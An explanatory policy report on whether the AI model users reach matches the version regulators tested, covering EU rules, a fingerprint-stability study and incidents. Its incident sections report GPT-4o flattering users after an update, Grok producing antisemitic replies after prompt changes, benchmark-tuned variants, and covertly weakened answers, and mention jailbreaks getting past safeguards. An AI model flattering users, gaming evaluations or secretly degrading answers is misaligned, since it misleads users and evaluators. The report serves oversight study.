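# Legal and contractual duties to serve the same AI model that regulators tested

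## What it means to serve the model that was tested

Governments and independent evaluators test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, before developers release them. The government testing body in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, and in Britain it is the AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. Testers look for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and for ways around the developer's protections. Testing lasts days or weeks, but the developer then offers the model to the public for months or years and keeps changing what it offers. How far a test result applies to the model answering requests today depends on how closely that model matches what the testers examined, and on whether any law, agreement or contract requires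 the developer to keep the two the same.

The *tested model* is the exact model and settings that a regulator, institute or outside evaluator examined. The *served model* is the model and settings that answer users' requests at a given time. Concern that the two may differ predates most of the rules that now address it. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, treated it as an instance of the "edit problem": whoever stores a piece of information can alter it before passing it on, and the recipient cannot tell. They wanted a process to confirm that a deployed model is the exact version that auditors had approved. Confirming this is not simple, because a model is more than a single file.

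### From training to a user's screen

A language model's *weights*, the very large collection of numbers it learns in training, largely determine its behaviour. Training begins with pre-training, in which the developer adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant, using example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers over worse ones. Much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from this stage.

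During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints* or snapshots. Testers who start before training ends can only receive a checkpoint that already exists. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), outside evaluators tested the model's refusals on an early snapshot, while xAI's reported results come from the final deployed checkpoint unless it states otherwise. Giving testers more time can widen the gap between the tested and released versions. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as adequate for most evaluations, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may change so much in that period that the evaluators' version is too different from the one released. To give testers both enough time and the finished model,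 the developer has to finish the model and then wait before releasing it.

Even the final checkpoint answers nobody by itself. A user's message reaches it through several layers, any of which can alter the answer.

The *system prompt* is text that the developer places ahead of the user's message. Anthropic found that safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt made Claude Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the bare API (the interface through which other companies' programs send requests). xAI puts such instructions into the API itself. Its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed opening passage that reminds the model of the company's safety policy, as well as filters on user input.

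Those filters belong to the *safeguards*, the measures against misuse. Some safeguards, such as refusal training, are built into the weights. Others are separate programs, usually called classifiers, that scan inputs and outputs for signs of misuse such as weapons work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report on tests and risks published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, shows how much the separate programs matter. The two products have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has classifiers that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users.

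Another factor is *routing*, the choice of which model receives a request. When a classifier flagged a request to the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's own apps sent it to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release, and told the user. The main API by default blocked the request and returned a reason. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. A test of Fable 5's cyber skills through the public product would therefore have largely measured another model.

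*Numerical precision* is less visible. Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, each of which can take about 65,000 values. To save memory and time, they may round the weights to 8 bits (256 values) or 4 bits (16 values), which is called quantisation. For example, if the rounded values are one sixteenth apart, a weight of 0.7312 becomes 0.75. For a model with a trillion weights, going from 16 bits to 4 cuts storage from two terabytes to half a terabyte. Each rounding error is small, but there are many of them, and whether they add up to a difference that would matter to a safety tester has to be measured.

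The last components are the inference settings, which control things like how much randomness goes into choosing each word; the tools the model may use, such as web search; and the *serving software* that converts text and images into numbers and runs the model on its chips. These are mostly routine technical details, but changing them can affect how well the model performs. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how images were encoded for them. The fix improved the models' results on visual tasks, but their names stayed the same. OpenAI's *Changelog* advises customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

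All of this together, from weights to serving software, is the *configuration*.

### What a model's name fixes

The name that a customer sees does not fix any of these layers, because the developer's servers determine what stands behind it afresh with each request. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) formalize this in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration that a name *i* leads to on an occasion *c*. The name is stable over a context *C* (a period, a country, a group of users) if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. If it is not stable, a safety claim attached to the name is "unbound". The claim may be true of the configuration that the evaluators examined, but nobody can identify that configuration from the name. In Ristea and Mavroudis's measurements, even the dated names that OpenAI offers as fixed versions were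 not stable.

Some model names are designed to change what they refer to. OpenAI regularly repoints "chat-latest" to the newest model in ChatGPT and recommends other names for production use. The model behind a name that looks fixed can also change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) is dated 4 May 2026, and on 28 May OpenAI announced an update to GPT-5.5 Instant, in ChatGPT and the API, without changing the name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that its comparison scores for older models may reflect later versions of those models and so may differ from the scores published at launch. Users can also get different behavior under the same name on the same day, because OpenAI makes Astra refuse a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk.

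A date in a model's name, or the lack of one, is weak evidence of whether the model will change. OpenAI's documentation describes snapshots as a way to lock in a version, but the only snapshot listed on its *GPT-6 Astra* page is the undated name. Anthropic dropped dates from its names with the Claude 4.6 generation, yet it makes a firmer promise than OpenAI. Its *Model IDs and versioning* guarantees that the weights behind a model ID never change and that an updated version gets a new ID. The same page says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change under a constant ID, occasionally causing minor differences in behaviour. (It also says that Anthropic does not update the "configuration" of an existing ID, so Anthropic must be using that word more narrowly than it is used here.) A name therefore fixes at most the weights, and that depends on the developer's promise.

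### Why testers receive versions without safeguards

The differences described so far between tested and served models are by-products of schedules and maintenance, but another is deliberate. If a model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, a tester cannot tell whether it is unable to answer or was trained to refuse. Developers therefore prepare a "helpful-only" version, without the refusal training, and may switch off the classifiers as well. Charnock and colleagues explain that protections on the public product can hide the full extent of a model's capability. That full capability matters because protections fail. Users find "jailbreaks", prompts that get past them, and a thief who steals the weights can run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic judged that a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of reaching the unprotected biological capabilities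 of Mythos 5, for instance by stealing the weights.

Good testing uses more than one version of a model. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving the two institutes models that ranged from completely unprotected to fully safeguarded. The government teams could develop an attack on an unprotected model, then refine it against progressively stronger defences. The helpful-only versions also let them score harmful outputs precisely and measure capability. OpenAI ran the published safe-completion and jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra without the outer layer of safeguards, to see whether the model itself behaved acceptably.

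A low score on such a test is informative about the model that the public gets, because if the unprotected version cannot design a weapon after skilled people have tried hard to make it do so, a filter will not supply the missing ability. A high score does not show whether an ordinary user could reach the capability, which only a test of the protected configuration can answer. Even the inference from a low score assumes that the two versions have similar capabilities, although refusal training changes the weights and the helpful-only version often comes from an earlier checkpoint. For Mythos 5, the expert red-teaming, the trials of how much the model helped people, and the automated tests on known biological weapons all used an earlier helpful-only version. Anthropic noticed that this version sometimes considered refusing or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, so the results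 may slightly understate its capabilities. Anthropic did not directly compare it with the final model, but expected the dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. That expectation is reasonable given how closely the versions are related, but anyone who cites those tests as evidence about the released product is relying heavily on it.

A rule that only required developers to serve the model testers examined could, read literally, force them to release a version with no protections. Any such rule therefore has to specify which tested version it covers and what has to match.

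### Three senses of "the same"

The strictest reading, *identical configuration*, requires the same weights, system prompt, safeguards, tools, settings and software. Hardly any hosted service would satisfy it for long. *Identical weights* is a narrower requirement and much easier to check, because a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) reveals any alteration. But models with the same weights can behave differently. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and are offered separately solely because they respond differently to a request for help with a cyberattack.

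*Equivalent behaviour* is presumably what most people care about, but it is also the hardest to establish. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the comparison is statistical, and it covers only the questions in the test. Two systems may give the same answers to all of those questions and differ on the next prompt. Ristea and Mavroudis add that a provider who knows the test questions could tune a changed system to give the old answers to them.

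*Version identity* will here mean that the served model has the same weights as the tested model and, where a rule says so, the same safeguards and settings. The qualification matters, as an example shows. Suppose that a government institute tests a model both with and without its safeguards, and that the developer releases exactly the protected version that the institute examined. Over the following months the developer makes three changes:

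- **Change (a):** it updates a misuse filter. The weights stay the same and the configuration does not. The product may become safer or less safe, depending on what the new filter lets through.
- **Change (b):** it serves the weights at lower numerical precision to save money. Nobody has trained the model further, yet the stored numbers are different and a hash of the file would no longer match. Behaviour may be nearly the same, or may not be.
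- **Change (c):** it adds post-training that raises the model's capability. Weights, configuration and behaviour all change, and the institute's finding about the ceiling of capability no longer holds.

Changes of the first kind are routine. Anthropic changed one of Fable 5's new safeguards within two days of release, so that requests about building frontier language models would fall back to an Opus model. The closest published example of change (c) is perhaps GPT-5.6 Cyber, which OpenAI trained specially for security work. But OpenAI gave it a separate name and requires separate approval for access, whereas the developer in the example keeps the old name.

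### Three kinds of duty

A law or contract could respond to these changes in three ways. The first is an *identity duty*, which allows the developer to serve only what was tested. It preserves the full value of the test and forbids change (c) outright. It forbids change (b) only if rounded weights count as different weights, which a drafter could easily forget to specify. Change (a) is awkward because it includes repairs to safeguards. Government testers found holes in Anthropic's classifiers both before and after deployment, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the classifiers. An identity duty that covered safeguards would make every such repair a breach. If the duty covered only weights, it would permit the repairs, but it would also let the developer loosen a filter on which the test result had depended. Developers do loosen filters, sometimes for good reasons. Anthropic, for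 example, lets Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities at every level of access, and adjusted its classifiers to block fewer harmless requests than those of Fable 5 did at launch.

A *re-assessment duty* lets the developer change the model but requires it to assess the change first. All three changes are then possible, and the main question is how large a change must be to require assessment. Laws often use the term "substantial modification" for a change large enough to trigger new legal duties, and each law sets its own threshold or leaves it open. A threshold based on capability would cover change (c) but not change (a), even if the developer had badly weakened the filter. It also matters whether the developer checks the new version itself or the institute tests it again.

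The lightest of the three is a *disclosure duty*, under which the developer must report or publish a change. For example, Anthropic's card for Fable 5 opens with a dated changelog that records the altered safeguard and lists the passages the company rewrote. Disclosure does not prevent any of the three changes, or by itself get the new version tested, but it lets the institute know that its result may no longer apply. Without that knowledge, as Ristea and Mavroudis point out, an auditor must either repeat the audit on a fixed schedule, even if nothing has changed, or treat every interaction as possibly involving an uncertified system.

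## Known differences between tested and served models

Since late 2024, developers and benchmark organisations have documented several cases in which the model people used differed from the tested one. Most involve public benchmarks or a developer's own checks, so they are better evidence of how models change than of how far any government's findings apply to the served model. Some cases involved a change to the weights, and others a change only to the system around them.

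### Different weights under the same name

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised a score that a different model had earned on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score, 1417, was second only to that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta's announcement attributed it to an "experimental chat version", a phrase that the programmer Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, said he had missed. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder reported that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena scored the version that anyone could download, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AiNews.

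Meta had not broken an explicit rule. LMArena did not forbid customised versions, and the entry's full name contained the word "Experimental" (heise online, *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*). LMArena's operators said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and they changed their policies (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The phrase in Meta's announcement might well have satisfied a loosely drafted disclosure duty, but a careful reader still thought the score was the released model's.

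The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored much lower on one benchmark than the preview tested before release. In December 2024, OpenAI let ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, test the preview. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported a score of 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released o3 the following April, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that this version scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium. On the high setting, it failed to return most of its answers. Seven of the 100 answers on medium were also missing and were counted as wrong, but the score would have been only 60% if all seven had been correct.

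OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that customers could not get as much computing per question as the preview had used. The preview's training had also included 75% of the benchmark's dataset. Nobody has published how much each difference contributed to the drop in score. For a safety tester, a preview that scores higher than the product is the safer error, because the test overstates what the product can do. But extra training or computing after a test could just as well make the released model more capable than the one tested.

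OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after the model's launch in May 2024, each with new post-training and therefore new weights. An update rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to a combination of changes, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI amended the system prompt on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, OpenAI had served the old model, the new one, the new one with an amended prompt, and the old one again, all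 under the name "GPT-4o".

OpenAI had assessed the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went ahead. A re-assessment duty would have helped only if it had required a test for sycophancy. A disclosure duty that let the developer decide which changes to report might also have failed, because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and did not proactively announce it. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes. Ristea and Mavroudis note that researchers who had evaluated GPT-4o a few days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

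### Changes to instructions and settings

Changing a few lines of a model's system prompt can alter its behaviour as sharply as new training. Two clear examples come from Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025 it briefly suppressed sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved change to the prompt. On 14 May another unauthorised change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic, and it began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recounts. xAI admitted in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change had circumvented its review process, and it promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

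That did not prevent another incident at about 11 pm on 7 July, when an update to other code that fed into the Grok bot restored discarded instructions. They told Grok not to fear offending "people who are politically correct" and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) describes the antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler that followed. The update stayed live for 16 hours. xAI stressed that the underlying language model was not involved, which means a hash of its weights would have matched before, during and after the incident. A week later, xAI also changed Grok 4's prompts. According to a company statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, when users asked for the model's opinion, it had been searching for what Musk or xAI thought and aligning itself with that.

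Uncertainty about which version of a model was in use can also hamper regulators. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Ristea and Mavroudis write that it remains unclear which version of the model produced the images and which version xAI deployed to fix the problem.

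Anthropic had a less alarming case in the spring of 2026, when users complained that Claude Code, its programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* identifies three causes:

- On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to make answers faster. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It fixed this on 10 April.
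- On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. It removed the line on 20 April.

The API was unaffected throughout, so an evaluator testing the same models there would have noticed nothing. Anthropic's own evaluations did not at first reproduce the reported problems. The prompt line had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations showed that it lowered results on one test by 3%.

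In those cases the developer either did not intend the harm or did not foresee it, but with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately hid a difference. At launch in June 2026, the model kept answering requests about building frontier language models, but Anthropic could make those answers less useful without telling the user. The original system card, which Willison (2026) quoted before Anthropic revised it, listed possible methods, including modifying the prompt, steering vectors (numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction) and parameter-efficient fine-tuning (training a small set of weights and leaving the rest alone). With fine-tuning, even the weights could differ from one request to the next.

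Anthropic expected Fable 5's invisible safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics told Fortune (2026) that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't. Anthropic argued that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because people can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms (in a post shared by the forum user frb1 as *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*). That argument is reasonable for misuse, but an outside evaluator who used the public product to measure Fable 5's skill at AI development could have tested a weakened model with no way of telling. Anthropic switched to a visible fallback within days.

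### Faults in the serving system

In April 2024, when users complained that Claude 3 had got worse since its launch, Anthropic's Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran exactly the same software, and that he could not see where drift could arise (quoted in Willison, 2024). In August 2025, drift arose in three places at the same time.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports the company's account that separate infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of several Claude models during August and early September 2025, without changing what the models had learned. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected. The Decoder reported that some requests went to the wrong servers and some answers contained stray characters or broken code. The causes were hard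 to find because Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and the symptoms differed between them. One bug affected Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, according to the company notice that Willison (2025) quoted.

Anthropic said that it never lowers quality deliberately, and the evidence fits an accident. The company's internal checks missed the problem, which came to light only after many users complained. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, was still adding affected models on 12 September, when it listed Claude Opus 3. A developer cannot disclose or re-assess a change that it does not know it has made, so a duty to do either would not have caught this one early. A duty to keep the served model identical to the tested one would not have applied if it covered only the weights.

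### Safety tests on earlier checkpoints

Developers sometimes report in system cards that the tested and released versions of a model differ. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 is not entirely consistent about which version was tested. Its summary of risk findings says that all the evaluations in that part of the card ran on the final version, but a few pages later Anthropic explains that several scores came from an earlier helpful-only checkpoint. Participants in the expert trials on biological and chemical weapons generally used that checkpoint too.

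Anthropic gives several reasons why the results still apply. The final model tends to refuse such tasks, so testing it would have understated its abilities. The company calls the earlier checkpoint "representative", and it used the final model for automated tests that do not provoke refusals, such as designing RNA sequences. Anthropic also used the final version of its previous model, Mythos 5, in the exercise that produced that model's strongest sign of danger. In that exercise, three generalist and three specialist biologists each worked with an expert in language models to design defences against an engineered crop disease. Two of the generalists' teams outperformed all three specialists' teams.

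The difference between the red-teamed checkpoint and the served model matters more for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic concluded that the model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel biological or chemical weapon, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and poor technical calibration. Red-teamers had reported such weaknesses in the earlier checkpoint. Anthropic saw some of them in the final model too, but acknowledges that they may be more pronounced in the checkpoint. If they are, the red-teaming made the served model look less dangerous than it is. Anthropic still gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so less depends on its conclusion.

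### How often the backend changes

The public learns of incidents only when somebody notices them. Ristea and Mavroudis tried to measure change directly by applying their definition of a stable name to OpenAI's API.

Under that definition, a name can be stable for a day but not for a year, or for users in one country but not everywhere. A safety claim is *bound* if the name it uses refers to a single configuration throughout the context in which people will rely on the claim.

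The definition separates two claims in a statement such as "this model refuses to help with weapons". The first is that somebody evaluated a configuration and found that it refused, and the second is that people who later request the model by name will get that configuration. An evaluation can establish only the first. A measurement of GPT-4o's flattery on 23 April 2025 could have been accurate and still unbound for use over the following week.

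Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether model names are stable in practice using "system_fingerprint", a label that OpenAI's API attached to each response. OpenAI described the label as identifying the backend configuration. From 11 March to 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six model names in batches of 100 requests, always from one American account and with the randomness settings fixed. They collected 11,600 labels per name, or 69,600 in all. Because only the time of the requests changed on their side, they could attribute any variation in the labels to OpenAI's side.

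| Model name | Share of the most common fingerprint | Distinct fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

The labels varied under dated names too. They seem to carry some information about the model. The undated gpt-4o shared 121 labels with the August 2024 version, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the undated name leads to that version. The May and November versions shared no labels with any other name.

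But a changed fingerprint shows only that something in the backend changed, not necessarily the weights or the behaviour. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint covers, but differences in hardware and serving software are a likelier explanation than new weights. If each fingerprint stood for different weights, OpenAI would have served 223 versions of gpt-4.1 in 61 days, which is implausible. Ristea and Mavroudis count a name as unstable when it leads to "materially different" configurations, and fingerprints alone cannot establish that a difference is material. They also say that anyone trying to recognise a model from its answers should treat this variation as noise rather than evidence that the model has changed.

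Even a constant label would have been weak evidence that the system had not changed, because outsiders do not know whether the label changes when OpenAI edits a filter or a system prompt. The survey covered older models from a single company, and it would be hard to extend to newer ones because OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer Responses API. Auditors will therefore need other ways to detect a change.

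## What the EU requires when a general-purpose model changes

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires developers of the most powerful models to keep assessing a model's risks for as long as the model exists, but no EU rule requires any developer to keep serving the model that was tested. A voluntary code of practice specifies which changes need a new assessment before they reach users. Under both, the developer is responsible for the testing and is the first to judge whether a change matters.

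### Who tests the model

The Act has a separate chapter on *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The chapter's duties fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. For frontier models, the provider is normally the developer.

Article 53 requires the developer to keep technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the documentation covers the model's architecture, training and testing, and the data, computing power and energy used. The developer must also give documentation to companies that build the model into their products, and must keep both sets up to date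 throughout the model's life. The developer must therefore record changes to the model, but the AI Office sees that record only if it asks.

Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious harm across the EU that is specific to the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic computer calculations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

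The EU does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends. The developer does not have to wait for a reply before releasing the model. The Commission can also evaluate a model and, since August 2026, fine its developer.

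A developer whose model exceeds the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission agrees, the Article 55 duties no longer apply, but the developer must notify the Commission again if any fact behind the decision changes substantially, and the Commission may then reverse its decision. This is the closest these rules come to a finding that lapses when the model changes, and it applies only to decisions that a model does not pose systemic risk.

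### When a changed model is still the same model

The Act does not define where one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) take a broad view, in which a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and anything the developer does to it afterwards, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission chose this reading because techniques such as quantisation, merging weights and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) make any other boundary hard to draw.

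The model therefore remains the same in law after all three changes in the running example: the updated misuse filter, the lower numerical precision, and even change (c), the post-training that raises the model's capability. This legal test is close to the opposite of version identity, because a model stays the same in law through almost any change to its weights.

The broad definition helps regulators because a developer cannot shed its duties by retraining and renaming a model. In the European Commission's view, the developer must assess systemic risk continuously, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and "before key decisions in the lifecycle of the model". But the definition also narrows any duty that applies before a model is "placed on the market", which the Act defines as the *first* time a model becomes available in the EU. If a new version is still the same model, its release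 is not a first release, so any duty to assess it beforehand must have another source.

The same reasoning affects deadlines. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act, and the Commission applies that date throughout a model's lifecycle. If a developer first released a model in July 2025 and post-trains a new version in 2026, the 2027 deadline therefore appears to cover the new version too.

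The Commission had considered a narrower definition. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* explains that the draft would have treated a developer's own modification as a new model if it used more than a third of the original training compute. For models with systemic risk, a significant change in that risk would also have made the modification a new model. This second test would have suited a safety tester well because it was based on the effect of a change rather than its size. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, confirms that in the final version the compute threshold never applies to the original developer.

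A "downstream modifier", such as a company that fine-tunes another company's model, becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 2 × 10²⁵. If the modifier cannot determine or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A modifier that becomes a provider by modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties.

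The Commission reasons that the original developer cannot foresee the effects of modifications that reach the compute threshold, and it concedes that few currently do. Compute is easy to count but measures danger poorly, since fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in pre-training. A company that did this to a downloadable model and served the result would probably not become its provider, although the threshold is only an indicator and the Commission could look at the actual change in risk. For fine-tuning through a developer's API, the Commission suggests that control of the weights may help to decide who made the modification, which points towards the developer when the weights never leave its servers.

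### What the developer reports

The EU's Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts and published on 10 July 2025, supplies the detail that Article 55 lacks. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the rules on changes and covers only models with systemic risk.

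Unlike the guidelines, this chapter has terms for different versions of a model. One model may have many versions, including some fine-tuned for different purposes and some with different tools or safeguards. When a developer assesses systemic risk, "model" means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced versions, those same versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions. A developer therefore cannot satisfy the Code by assessing just the filtered product or just the helpful-only version that testers often receive.

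Before releasing a model, the developer writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, the report describes each version that is or will be on the market, and how the versions differ in risks and safeguards. It must also include the system prompt and a specification of how the developer intends the model to behave. If such a report had existed for Grok in 2025, the AI Office could have compared the prompt on file with the one that produced the antisemitic posts. The comparison would not have been conclusive, because the Code does not require a new report each time a prompt changes.

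Measure 7.2 calls for a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and for the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. This may be the most useful passage for anyone worried about later changes, because the conditions can commit a developer in advance to treating certain changes as important. For example, a developer might write that its justification holds only while the model scores below a stated level on a virology test, or only while a particular classifier is running. But the developer drafts the conditions, and a vague one such as "if capabilities increase significantly" would commit it to very little.

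The justification must also include a safety margin that allows for, among other things, improvements in capability after the assessment. Some margin is sensible, but a developer with a generous one can train the model a good deal further before its justification fails, so a reader of the report needs to know how the developer set the margin.

The AI Office also learns from the report which techniques the developer intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, and how future versions may differ in capabilities and tendencies. The report must compare test scores across versions. However, Measure 7.1 calls for descriptions of versions rather than identifiers, and a description cannot show that the weights on a server are the ones the report describes.

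The Code's Transparency chapter comes closer, with a Model Documentation Form for meeting the Article 53 duties. The form has an entry for the model's name and public versions and another for its "authenticity". The suggested evidence of authenticity is a secure hash if the developer distributes the model's files, or the endpoint's address if it offers the model as a service. A hash would show whether two downloaded copies have the same weights. The form helps much less with a hosted model, because the developer can change the model without changing its address or name.

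The safety chapter includes two other measures that could provide evidence of a model's identity. Developers are to keep an internal registry of every device and location where they store unreleased weights, and to use secure hardware with attestation "as appropriate" while those weights are in use. (Attestation is a signed statement from the hardware about the software and weights it is running.) Both measures are meant to prevent theft, and the Code does not require developers to show either record to a customer or evaluator as proof of which model is running.

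### When a change needs a new assessment

Measure 7.6 contains the central rule. A developer must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification for accepting the risks. The examples include:

- one of the developer's own conditions under Measure 7.2 comes true;
- the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, for instance through further post-training, new tools or more computing per answer;
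- people use the model in materially different ways, or build it into different systems;
- the model, or a similar one, is involved in a serious incident or a near miss;
- new evidence suggests that the original assessment was materially wrong.

"Propensities" are a model's tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, and "affordances" are what its surroundings allow it to do. The list therefore covers parts of the configuration as well as the weights. A developer that gave an unchanged model access to powerful new tools could trigger the rule.

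If the trigger is a deliberate change, the developer must complete both the updated report and a full risk assessment before it makes the change available on the market. In the assessment, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again, and it may proceed only once it has found the risks acceptable. It need not repeat earlier work that still applies.

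For other triggers, such as an incident or a new discovery about the model, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the problem. For accidents such as Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs of August 2025, that period can only start once the developer knows about them.

The developer must also give the AI Office an updated report on each of its most capable models on the market at least every six months, based on another full assessment. It may skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. Once a model is no longer among the developer's most capable, the developer does not have to send these six-month updates, even if many people still use the model.

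Measure 7.7 sets the delivery dates, which produce the following timetable.

| Event | When the developer must assess | When the AI Office gets the report |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a model | Before release | By the time of release |
| Deliberate change that materially undermines the safety justification | Before the change reaches the market | Within five business days after the developer approves the updated report |
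| Incident or discovery that materially undermines it | Within a reasonable time after the developer learns of it | Within five business days after the developer approves the updated report |
| Six months since the last report on a top model, with no exception | In time for the update | At least every six months |
| Change that the developer judges immaterial | Lighter checks at points the developer has chosen | No separate report |

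Because the developer has five business days after approving an update, it can release a materially changed model on a Monday and deliver the report the following Monday. It may delay a report or update by up to 15 more business days if the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim version immediately. The interim version must contain the safety justification and any new information that changes the wider risk picture. The AI Office may therefore receive the full report only after the public has been using the changed model for some weeks.

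### What outside evaluators see

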